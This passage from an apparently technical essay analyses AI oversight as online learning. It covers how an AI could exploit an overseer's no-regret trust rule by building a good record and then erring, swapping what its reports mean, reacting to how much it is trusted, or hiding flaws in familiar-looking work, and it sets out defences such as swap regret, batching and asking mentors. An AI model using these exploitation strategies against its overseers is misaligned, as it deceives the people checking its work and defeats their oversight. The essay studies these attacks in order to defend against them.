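The manipulation works on every *mean-based* learner, a class that Mark Braverman and colleagues defined in 2018. Let $\sigma_t(a)$ be the total payoff option $a$ would have given up to round $t$. A learner is $\gamma$-mean-based if

$$\sigma_t(a)<\sigma_t(b)-\gamma T\;\text{ for some } b\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \Pr[\text{choose } a]\le\gamma.$$

A learner is mean-based if $\gamma$ goes to zero as $T$ grows. Hedge, follow-the-perturbed-leader and common versions of EXP3 are all mean-based. Over 1,000 tasks, Hedge with a learning rate of 0.075 satisfies the condition with $\gamma\approx0.042$, so when an option is 42 units behind, Hedge chooses it at most 4.2% of the time.

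A manipulator can predict such a learner from the totals alone. Deng and colleagues therefore treat manipulation as steering a point whose coordinates are the totals. Each of the manipulator's actions moves the point in a known direction, and the learner's choice depends on which region the point is in. Only the differences between totals matter, so an overseer with two options has a single coordinate, the lead of one option over the other. An overseer with three options has two coordinates, and the AI can approach the same region by different routes. Deng and colleagues conjecture that the best plan either has at most as many phases as the learner has options or repeats a cycle of that length, possibly on a growing scale.

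Adding a third option, a quick check, makes the overseer in the running example vulnerable. Suppose the check takes 0.1 of effort and misses 40% of errors. An overseer who uses it loses 0.1 when the work is right and 0.5 on average when the work is wrong. The AI gains 1 from every error that gets through. Its best announced policy is to err half the time, because the overseer is then just willing to use the quick check, and 0.2 errors per task get through.

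Instead, the AI gets the first 500 tasks right and the next 500 wrong. An overseer that always picks the option with the lowest total loss so far accepts the first 100 wrong answers outright and puts the other 400 through the quick check. The check misses 160 of those, so 260 errors get through, or 0.26 per task. The overseer loses 300, the same as if it had always used the quick check or always worked by hand, so it has no regret. But doing the 400 checked tasks by hand would have reduced its loss by 80.

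The AI can also exploit stale totals without controlling its accuracy, just by changing what its reports mean. Lin and Chen show this in a three-option game with two equally likely states of the world, which only the sender sees. For the first half, it sends one signal in state A and another in state B, and then it swaps them. Their sender averages about one half per round, although its commitment value is 0. (The proof needs the middle option to give the sender 0 in both states. With the −2 printed for one of them, we find that the gain would cancel out.)

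A purely hostile AI, whose gain is always exactly the overseer's loss, can't earn trust in order to exploit it. Deng and colleagues prove that ordinary no-regret learning holds such an AI to its commitment value, however many options there are. Beyond that value, the AI can gain only the overseer's regret. *No Coin Left Behind* (2026) constructs strategies for two-player zero-sum games that make an FTRL learner's regret match its guaranteed upper bound, up to a constant factor. An AI whose interests partly overlap with the overseer's is more dangerous, because it can be helpful for a long time without hurting itself.

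### Swap regret and how to keep it low

To write swap regret for any number of options, let $p_t(a)$ be the probability of choosing option $a$ and $\ell_t(a)$ its loss. For a rule $\pi$ that assigns each option a replacement, which may be the option itself,

$$\text{SReg}_T=\max_{\pi}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_a p_t(a)\big[\ell_t(a)-\ell_t(\pi(a))\big].$$

In Hartline's game, the learner's swap regret is 450, because the learner would have done better playing Mid every time it played Right. In the quick-check example, the swap regret is 80.

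Blum and Mansour found a way to turn any no-regret algorithm into one with low swap regret. With Hedge and $K$ options, it works like this:

1. Start $K$ copies of Hedge, one for each option. The copy for option $a$ learns what to do in place of $a$.
2. On each task, let every copy recommend probabilities. Call $Q_t(a,b)$ the probability that the copy for $a$ gives to $b$.
3. Find probabilities $p_t$ that don't change when the copies act on them, so that $p_t(b)=\sum_a p_t(a)\,Q_t(a,b)$ for every $b$.
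4. Choose an option according to $p_t$.
5. When the outcome appears, charge the copy for $a$ the loss $p_t(a)\,\ell_t(b)$ for each option $b$.

For example, suppose the two options are "accept" and "by hand". The copy for "accept" recommends accepting with probability 0.9, and the copy for "by hand" recommends accepting with probability 0.3. Step 3 requires $p=0.9p+0.3(1-p)$, so trust is 0.75. Choosing a copy with probabilities 0.75 and 0.25 and following its advice leads to acceptance with probability 0.75 again.

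The proof relies on this balance. If each copy has regret at most $r$, then for every option $a$

$$\sum_t p_t(a)\sum_b Q_t(a,b)\,\ell_t(b)\;\le\;\sum_t p_t(a)\,\ell_t(\pi(a))+r.$$

By step 3, summing these over $a$ turns the left side into $\sum_t\sum_b p_t(b)\,\ell_t(b)$, which is the overseer's own loss. Swap regret is therefore at most $Kr$, which is 70 for three options and 1,000 tasks.

A finer count lowers the bound, because the copies share the losses between them. Hoeffding's lemma then contributes at most $\eta T/8$ for all the copies together, and the bound becomes

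$$\frac{K\ln K}{\eta}+\frac{\eta T}{8}=\sqrt{\frac{TK\ln K}{2}}$$

at the best learning rate. For three options and 1,000 tasks this is 41, compared with 23 for Hedge's ordinary regret.

In Hartline's game, this learner also switches from Left to Right soon after the leader switches to Down. But the learner almost never chose Right in the first half, so the copy for Right has hardly any record of those rounds. It learns only from the new rounds, where Mid is clearly best, so the learner soon moves to Mid. The leader then loses 2 per round instead of gaining 2.

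### Why low swap regret caps a manipulator

Hartline's proof groups the rounds by the option the learner chose. Let $\beta_b$ be the share of rounds in which it chose option $b$. The leader's actions over those rounds average to some mix, and $\rho_b$ is how much better per round the learner's best reply to that mix would have done than $b$. Swap regret per round is then $r=\sum_b\beta_b\rho_b$.

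Let $F(b,\rho)$ be the most the leader could gain by announcing a fixed mix if the learner chose $b$ whenever $b$ was within $\rho$ of its best reply. At $\rho=0$ this can't exceed the commitment value $V$. Finding $F$ is a linear programme, in which raising $\rho$ relaxes one constraint, so there is a constant $C$ with $F(b,\rho)\le V+C\rho$ for every $b$. The leader's average payoff is therefore at most

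$$\sum_b\beta_b F(b,\rho_b)\;\le\;\sum_b\beta_b\,(V+C\rho_b)\;=\;V+Cr.$$

Lin and Chen extend this to reports by treating each report and the overseer's choice together as a single, more detailed report. An AI that had announced those detailed reports in advance would have faced an overseer who responded almost optimally.

The constant $C$ can be large. In another of Hartline's games, the leader has a commitment value of 0 but gains 1 in each round where the learner makes a mistake that loses the learner only $\varepsilon$, so $C=1/\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon=0.01$, the bound just given for two options guarantees that the leader gains less than 0.1 per round only after about 690,000 rounds. An AI that gains a lot from mistakes that barely hurt the overseer can exploit them for a long time.

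Low swap regret is also necessary to keep a manipulator from beating its commitment value. In *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games*, Mansour, Mohri and colleagues (2022) take any algorithm with swap regret $R$ on some sequence and build a game in which a manipulator gains $R/2$ more than its total commitment value. They set the manipulator's payoff to half of what the learner would have gained by swapping actions. A manipulator that announces a fixed mix of actions gets at most 0, because the learner best-responds and no swap would improve the learner's payoff. The manipulator can get $R/2$ by replaying the sequence on which the algorithm has swap regret $R$.

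An overseer with high swap regret is in danger only if the AI's payoffs reward exploiting that weakness. An overseer that doesn't know those payoffs can't rule this out.

### When the overseer has private information

Even with two options, the cap fails if the overseer knows something relevant that the AI doesn't. Suppose working by hand loses 0.25 on half of the tasks and 0.5 on the others, and only the overseer can tell which is which. The overseer runs a separate copy of Hedge for each kind of task. The AI gains 1 from each accepted error.

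If the AI announces that it errs 25% of the time, the overseer accepts everything. If it announces 50%, the overseer accepts only the tasks that are harder to do by hand. Either way, the AI gains 0.25 per task, which is its commitment value.

Now suppose the AI gets 500 tasks right and then 500 wrong. On the harder tasks, the overseer builds up enough of a lead to keep accepting to the end, including 250 errors. On the easier tasks, the lead runs out a third of the way through the second half, after 83 errors. The AI gains 333, or 0.33 per task. Mansour and colleagues present this as a game between a seller who sets prices of 0 or 1 and a buyer with a private value. They put the seller's gain at 3/8 per round, but we calculate 1/3, which still exceeds the commitment value.

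Each copy has low swap regret on its own tasks. But when the copy for easier tasks stops accepting work, this shows that the AI has changed, and the copy for harder tasks doesn't use that information. Merging the copies would be no better, since an AI could then err 37.5% of the time and still have all its work accepted. Mansour and colleagues prove that separate copies limit the AI's gain to the average of what it could gain by announcing a policy for each kind of task, which is also 0.375 here.

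Their remedy is to treat a complete plan as one option, such as "accept the harder tasks and do the easier ones by hand". The overseer here has four plans. If it runs Blum and Mansour's construction over all four, it can notice that it used this one only while the AI was always wrong. Mansour and colleagues call the measure *polytope swap regret*. When several mixtures of plans could produce the overseer's probabilities, the measure uses the mixture with the lowest regret. Keeping polytope swap regret low is enough to hold the AI to its commitment value, and they conjecture that it is also necessary.

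The number of plans grows exponentially with the number of kinds of task. With two kinds there are four plans, and the bound over 1,000 tasks is 53. With ten kinds there are 1,024 plans and the bound is about 1,900, which is useless because the overseer can't lose more than 1,000. Mansour and colleagues suspect that no algorithm avoids this growth.

Braverman and colleagues showed that a seller can extract almost all the value of a trade from a mean-based buyer with a private value, as *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) recounts. An overseer that privately knows how much an error would matter is in a similar position, although the AI would need to know a good deal about how the overseer learns.

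### Several overseers

Low swap regret protects a single learner from manipulation, but two learners who each have it can still be manipulated together. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (2026) gives an example in which two learners both use Blum and Mansour's construction. Each wants to match the manipulator's choice of 0 or 1, and the manipulator wants them to disagree. If the manipulator announced that it would favour one number, both learners would choose it and agree. By alternating between 0 and 1, the manipulator can keep each learner choosing either number with close to equal probability. The learners draw independently, so they disagree about half the time.

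An organisation with two reviewers could face the same problem if the AI benefited from making them disagree, for instance because disagreements went to a more lenient third person. If the reviewers shared one random draw, they would always make the same choice, which would stop this trick but also remove the benefit of a second opinion.

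## What a low-regret record does not guarantee

Swap regret, like ordinary regret, treats the AI's record as fixed, and the bounds on both assume that the overseer loses at most 1 on any task. An overseer with low regret can therefore still do badly if the AI reacts to how much the overseer trusts it, or if one task can cause a far larger loss than the rest.

### An AI that reacts to trust

Suppose the AI gets a task right unless the overseer accepted its previous piece of work. An overseer that always works by hand then sees an AI that is always right. On that record, always accepting would have lost nothing, so the overseer's regret is its whole loss from working by hand, 0.3 per task. But if it had accepted everything, the AI would have been wrong on every task after the first, at a loss of 1 per task, so working by hand was the better policy despite its high regret.

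Suppose the AI is right only if the overseer accepted its previous work, perhaps because it gets useful feedback only on accepted work. An overseer that always works by hand finds the AI always wrong, so it has no regret. Yet if it had always accepted, it would have lost almost nothing. Hedge makes the same mistake. At trust $p$, the lead changes by $p-0.7$ per task on average. If trust starts at 0.5, the lead tends to fall, which lowers trust and makes the AI wrong more often. Trust nearly always falls to 0, even under full feedback, because the overseer sees only how the AI performs when distrusted.

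Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, define *policy regret* to deal with this problem. Let $\ell_t(a_1,\dots,a_t)$ be the loss on task $t$ after the decisions $a_1,\dots,a_t$. Ordinary regret and policy regret are

$$\sum_t \ell_t(a_1,\dots,a_t)-\min_c\sum_t \ell_t(a_1,\dots,a_{t-1},c)$$

and

$$\sum_t \ell_t(a_1,\dots,a_t)-\min_c\sum_t \ell_t(c,\dots,c).$$

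Ordinary regret is calculated with the AI's reactions to the overseer's real decisions held fixed, while policy regret accounts for how the AI would have reacted if the overseer had made the alternative choice from the start.

| AI | Overseer | Loss per task | Regret per task | Policy regret per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| errs after acceptance | always by hand | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| errs after acceptance | always accepts | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
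| errs after acceptance | Hedge | about 0.3 | about 0 | about 0 |
| errs after rejection | always by hand | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| errs after rejection | always accepts | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| errs after rejection | Hedge | about 0.3 | about 0 | about 0.3 |

An organisation with full feedback can calculate ordinary regret from its logs, but not policy regret, because the logs don't show how the AI would have behaved under a different policy.

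### When policy regret can be kept low

No overseer can keep policy regret low against every AI with unlimited memory. Arora, Dekel and Tewari prove this with an adversary that bases every later loss on the learner's first decision. In the running example, the AI could be right forever if the overseer accepts its first piece of work, and wrong forever otherwise. Hedge, which accepts that first piece with probability 0.5, has an expected policy regret of about 150 over 1,000 tasks against this AI.

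Always accepting the first piece avoids this trap but not others. Suppose two AIs are both wrong on the first 100 tasks. One stays wrong, while the other is right from then on, but only if the overseer accepted all 100 wrong answers. The overseer can't tell them apart during those 100 tasks. If it accepts all 100 answers with probability $r$, its expected policy regret is at least $70r$ against the AI that stays wrong and at least $200(1-r)$ against the one that can improve. Whatever $r$ is, one of these bounds is more than 51. If the initial run of errors grows in proportion to the number of tasks, so does this regret.

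Policy regret can be kept low if the AI reacts only to the overseer's last $m$ decisions. The overseer divides the tasks into batches longer than $m$, makes the same choice throughout each batch, and updates its trust once per batch from the average loss. The first $m$ tasks of a batch may still reflect the previous choice, but the rest show how the AI behaves under the current one. If the underlying learner has regret at most $R(J)$ after $J$ rounds, batches of length $\tau$ give a policy regret of at most

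$$\tau R(T/\tau)+\frac{Tm}{\tau}+\tau.$$

The overseer should update only on the option it chose, since doing a task by hand doesn't show what the AI would have done if trusted. Using the EXP3 method for partial feedback, with $m=1$ and batches of ten, we calculate a regret bound of 0.22 per task after 1,000 tasks. With longer batches, the bound falls to 0.022 after a million tasks.

This bound grows like $T^{2/3}$, and in general no method can do much better. *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* (Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir, 2013) proves that an adversary with a memory of two rounds can force policy regret of that order, even if the learner sees what every option would have lost given its past decisions. The proof allows the range of possible losses to drift slowly over time.

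Sometimes an overseer can't keep both ordinary regret and policy regret low. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) gives an example. If a player made the same choice in the previous two rounds, it earns 0.5 for repeating that choice and 1 for switching. If its previous two choices differed, it earns nothing. The best policy is never to switch, which earns 0.5 per round. But this policy's ordinary regret is also 0.5 per round, because switching in any one round would have earned 1 in that round. A player can avoid ordinary regret only by earning almost nothing.

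The conflict disappears if both sides use *stable* no-regret algorithms, such as Hedge, whose choices hardly depend on the last few rounds. An AI trained on feedback from millions of users might also be stable with respect to any one of them. But the version of policy regret in this theorem changes only the last $m$ decisions, so it doesn't capture how the AI would have developed if the overseer had trusted it from the beginning.

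### Later results for repeated games

An overseer can learn faster if the AI reacts in a regular way. In *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries*, Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024) study games in which each decision can change the situation the players face next. They achieve policy regret of order $\sqrt T$ against an opponent that has a bounded memory, follows a fixed response rule and responds similarly to similar strategies. If the opponent always responds in its own best interest, the benchmark is the overseer's commitment value rather than the AI's. Low policy regret would then mean that the overseer does nearly as well as if it had announced the best standard for accepting work.

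*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) extends the $\sqrt T$ rate to a learner that sees only part of the situation, provided its observations are informative enough. The algorithm keeps one policy for a stretch of rounds and ends the stretch early if the data contradict its prediction. It also works if the opponent's memory fades geometrically instead of ending abruptly.

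These benchmarks still leave out strategies that respond to the AI. An overseer facing the AI that errs after acceptance could alternate between working by hand and accepting. It would then accept only right answers and lose 0.15 per task, half as much as with the best fixed choice. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) compares the learner with strategies that depend on the history of play. It is motivated by the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where two players do better by cooperating but each gains in any single round by defecting. Two players who start by cooperating and then copy each other's last move average 0.6, compared with 0.2 for ordinary no-regret learners. The copying players' ordinary regret nevertheless grows in proportion to $T$.

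Liu and colleagues prove that regret against this stronger benchmark can stay low only if the comparison strategy changes slowly and neither it nor the opponent has perfect recall. Limiting memory to the last few rounds isn't enough, because players can encode older information in their own moves. Similarly, an AI that could read only its latest report might mark each new report to record that the overseer once rejected its work.

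Their guarantees instead require the influence of past rounds to fade exponentially. For one of the efficient algorithms, this condition is very strict in a two-player game: if an AI is wrong 20% of the time after one history, it can be wrong at most 23% of the time after any other. Neither AI in the table would meet this condition. For now, batching seems the more practical protection against an AI that reacts strongly to recent decisions.

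### When one task can lose far more than the rest

Batching requires the overseer to trust the AI for several tasks in a row to find out what happens, which is reasonable only if it can afford the errors. If a single loss can be as large as $M$, Hedge's regret bound becomes

$$M\sqrt{\frac{T\ln K}{2}}.$$

Suppose accepting wrong work on one particular task out of 1,000 can lose 1,000, while doing any task by hand still loses 0.3. The regret bound then rises from 18.6 to 18,600, although doing all 1,000 tasks by hand would lose only 300.

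To get even this guarantee, the overseer must divide its learning rate by 1,000. Its trust would then rise only from 0.5 to 0.506 after 1,000 right results on ordinary tasks. If it kept the usual rate of 0.075, its trust would be almost 1 when the large task arrived after 999 right answers. An error on that task would bring its total loss to about 1,009 and its regret to about 709.

Accepting the large task is worthwhile only if the chance of an error is below 0.03% (0.3 divided by 1,000). Even if the AI is equally reliable on small and large tasks, the overseer needs about 10,000 correct results in a row to be 95% confident of this. The record is even weaker evidence if the AI can choose when to err, like the one that got 700 tasks right and then 300 wrong.

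The overseer can limit the damage by keeping separate trust records for different stakes. Suppose it can lose up to 1 on each of 900 tasks, up to 10 on each of another 90, and up to 100 on each of the remaining 10. One copy of Hedge run on all 1,000 tasks has a regret bound of 1,862. Running a separate copy for each group, with its own learning rate, lowers the combined bound to about 260, of which 186 comes from the ten highest-stakes tasks. Separate records also stop a good record on low-stakes tasks from raising trust on high-stakes ones.

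A new record contains no evidence, so at a starting trust of 0.5, the overseer could expect to lose 500 on its first task with a possible loss of 1,000. It should start that record at a trust close to 0, do such tasks by hand and compare the AI's answers with its own. If it relied on this record alone, it would need thousands of large tasks before accepting the AI's answer on one, so in practice it may never accept any.

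Unfamiliar tasks may need separate treatment for the same reason. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) consider a learner that can act or abstain. It sees no outcome when it abstains, and there is no limit to how much it can lose by acting. They assume that similar tasks have similar outcomes and that acting is beneficial on the most familiar task. If extremely unfamiliar tasks are common enough, a single trial made without regard to familiarity can have infinite expected regret. If every task is extremely unfamiliar, no learner can guarantee low regret, because it can't find out whether acting is safe without risking a huge loss.

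The algorithm acts only in a region around familiar tasks, and it stops acting in any part of that region where evidence has established harm. If tasks are drawn from a fixed distribution, its average regret goes to zero, but the number of tasks needed grows exponentially with the number of features describing each task.

### Asking for help when mistakes are irreparable

Another option is to ask someone who knows a safe action. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies a learner that can query a mentor on any task. The learner could be an overseeing program passing cases to a senior expert. The learner never observes how risky its actions were, and learns only from the mentor's choices.

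The learner tries to maximise its chance of getting through all the tasks without a catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm. If $s_t$ is the learner's chance of avoiding catastrophe on task $t$, given that none has happened yet, and $m_t$ is the mentor's, regret is

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}m_t-\prod_{t=1}^{T}s_t.$$

Small risks compound in the product. A learner that is 99.9% safe on each of 1,000 tasks has a 37% chance of getting through them all safely. Plaut and colleagues therefore want total regret, not just regret per task, to go to zero, along with the share of tasks on which the learner asks for help.

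In general, a learner that rarely asks its mentor for help cannot match the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe. Suppose each task is described by a number between 0 and 1, and that range is divided into 10,000 sections. In each section, one of two actions is always safe, and knowing which one gives no information about the other sections. The wrong action causes catastrophe with an average probability of 1 in 40,000. If the learner faces a million tasks spread evenly over the range and asks 1,000 questions, it has to guess on at least 900,000 tasks. It guesses wrong about 450,000 times, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000, whereas the mentor would have been certain to avoid it.

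A positive result needs two assumptions. The first is that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn when mistakes are harmless. The other is *local generalisation*: copying what the mentor did on a similar task is nearly as safe as doing what the mentor would do now. If $x$ is the current task, $x'$ an earlier one and $\mu_t(x,a)$ the chance of avoiding catastrophe with action $a$, then

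$$\big|\mu_t(x,\text{mentor's action at }x)-\mu_t(x,\text{mentor's action at }x')\big|\le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert.$$

The algorithm combines Hedge with a check for unfamiliar tasks:

1. Give a weight to each policy the mentor might be following.
2. On a small random share of tasks, ask the mentor and reduce the weight of every policy that would have chosen differently.
3. On the other tasks, draw a policy according to the weights and see what action it recommends.
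4. Find the most similar earlier task on which the mentor chose that action. If it is too different from the current one, ask the mentor.
5. Otherwise, take the recommended action.

Hedge limits how often the learner's action differs from the mentor's, and the check limits how dangerous each difference can be. Over $T$ tasks, each described by $n$ features, regret shrinks like $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$ and the number of questions grows like $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$, ignoring constants and logarithms. For a million tasks with one feature, these expressions give a regret of 0.01 and 100,000 questions. With ten features, they give a regret of 0.52 and about 720,000 questions, so the guarantee means little unless a few features capture everything relevant to safety.

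Local generalisation is also a demanding assumption for oversight. An AI would violate it by hiding a serious flaw in work that looks just like earlier safe work. The overseer would see nothing unfamiliar, so it would have no reason to ask.

In a follow-up, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) let actions permanently change which situations the learner can reach. They reject any regret measure that evaluates the learner only from the situations it has got itself into. A learner caught in a permanent trap would score perfectly on such a measure from then on, because nothing it does makes any difference. They instead compare the learner with a mentor that starts in the same place and follows its own path. Under similar assumptions, regret per task and the rate of asking for help both go to zero.

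A Bayesian learner can have a different reason to ask for help. In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026), the agent's real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but it believes that a large loss, a reward of $-L$, is possible. Once it has learned to expect good rewards, trying anything new offers little gain and risks a large loss. If its predicted value falls to −1, a mentor takes over. Mentors also take over at random, less often over time, so that the agent learns from them.

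Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually does at least about as well as its best mentor almost all the time. They also prove that sufficiently simple kinds of unprecedented event happen only when a mentor is in control, which protects against catastrophes the mentors would avoid. But the agent is idealised, and no computer could carry out its exact calculations.

### The low-stakes argument

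Paul Christiano's *Low Stakes Alignment* sets catastrophes aside by assuming that no small number of decisions matters much. Developers could then keep retraining an AI on the decisions it faced. The AI might behave badly when circumstances changed, but retraining would correct it before the harm became serious. Christiano concludes that the main remaining problem would be finding a good training objective.

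Let $\rho$ be the most that one decision can change the total value of what happens, and $k$ the number of decisions that pass before training can take a result into account. The goal is to keep the total shortfall, compared with an AI that always acts as intended, within a constant multiple of

$$\rho\,k\sqrt T.$$

Christiano scores each decision by how well things would go if the AI acted as intended from then on. The total shortfall is the sum of the shortfalls from the individual decisions, and standard regret bounds apply if the training problem is convex. This scoring also works when the AI's present choices affect later tasks, because it attributes those effects to the choices that caused them.

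The argument isn't a proof for neural networks, because they don't meet the convexity condition. Christiano expects a similar result if the comparison is with the best AI that training can find, and says the experiments he knows of are broadly consistent with this. Nobody can calculate the ideal scores either, because some consequences take years to appear. Christiano would accept an AI that does as well in expectation as one that acts as intended, given what people can know at the time.

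The stakes can be high even when each decision is small. An AI that makes a million decisions a day and is retrained weekly makes seven million before its developers can correct it, and the same error may affect every decision. The argument also assumes that AI systems can't quickly corrupt their own training or take resources from people. If some tasks carry a possible loss of 1,000, the overseer would have to handle them separately before applying the argument to the rest.

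A later reviewer of Christiano's post thinks current techniques are good enough to call the low-stakes problem solved, though without anything close to a formal proof. I find this too optimistic, because the overseer still has to recognise bad outcomes, and inflated reports like those in Owen and Bye's experiment can make that hard. Christiano accepts that thousands of small changes, none of which people understand, could still cause great harm. An overseer that recorded each change as right would have no regret from accepting them.
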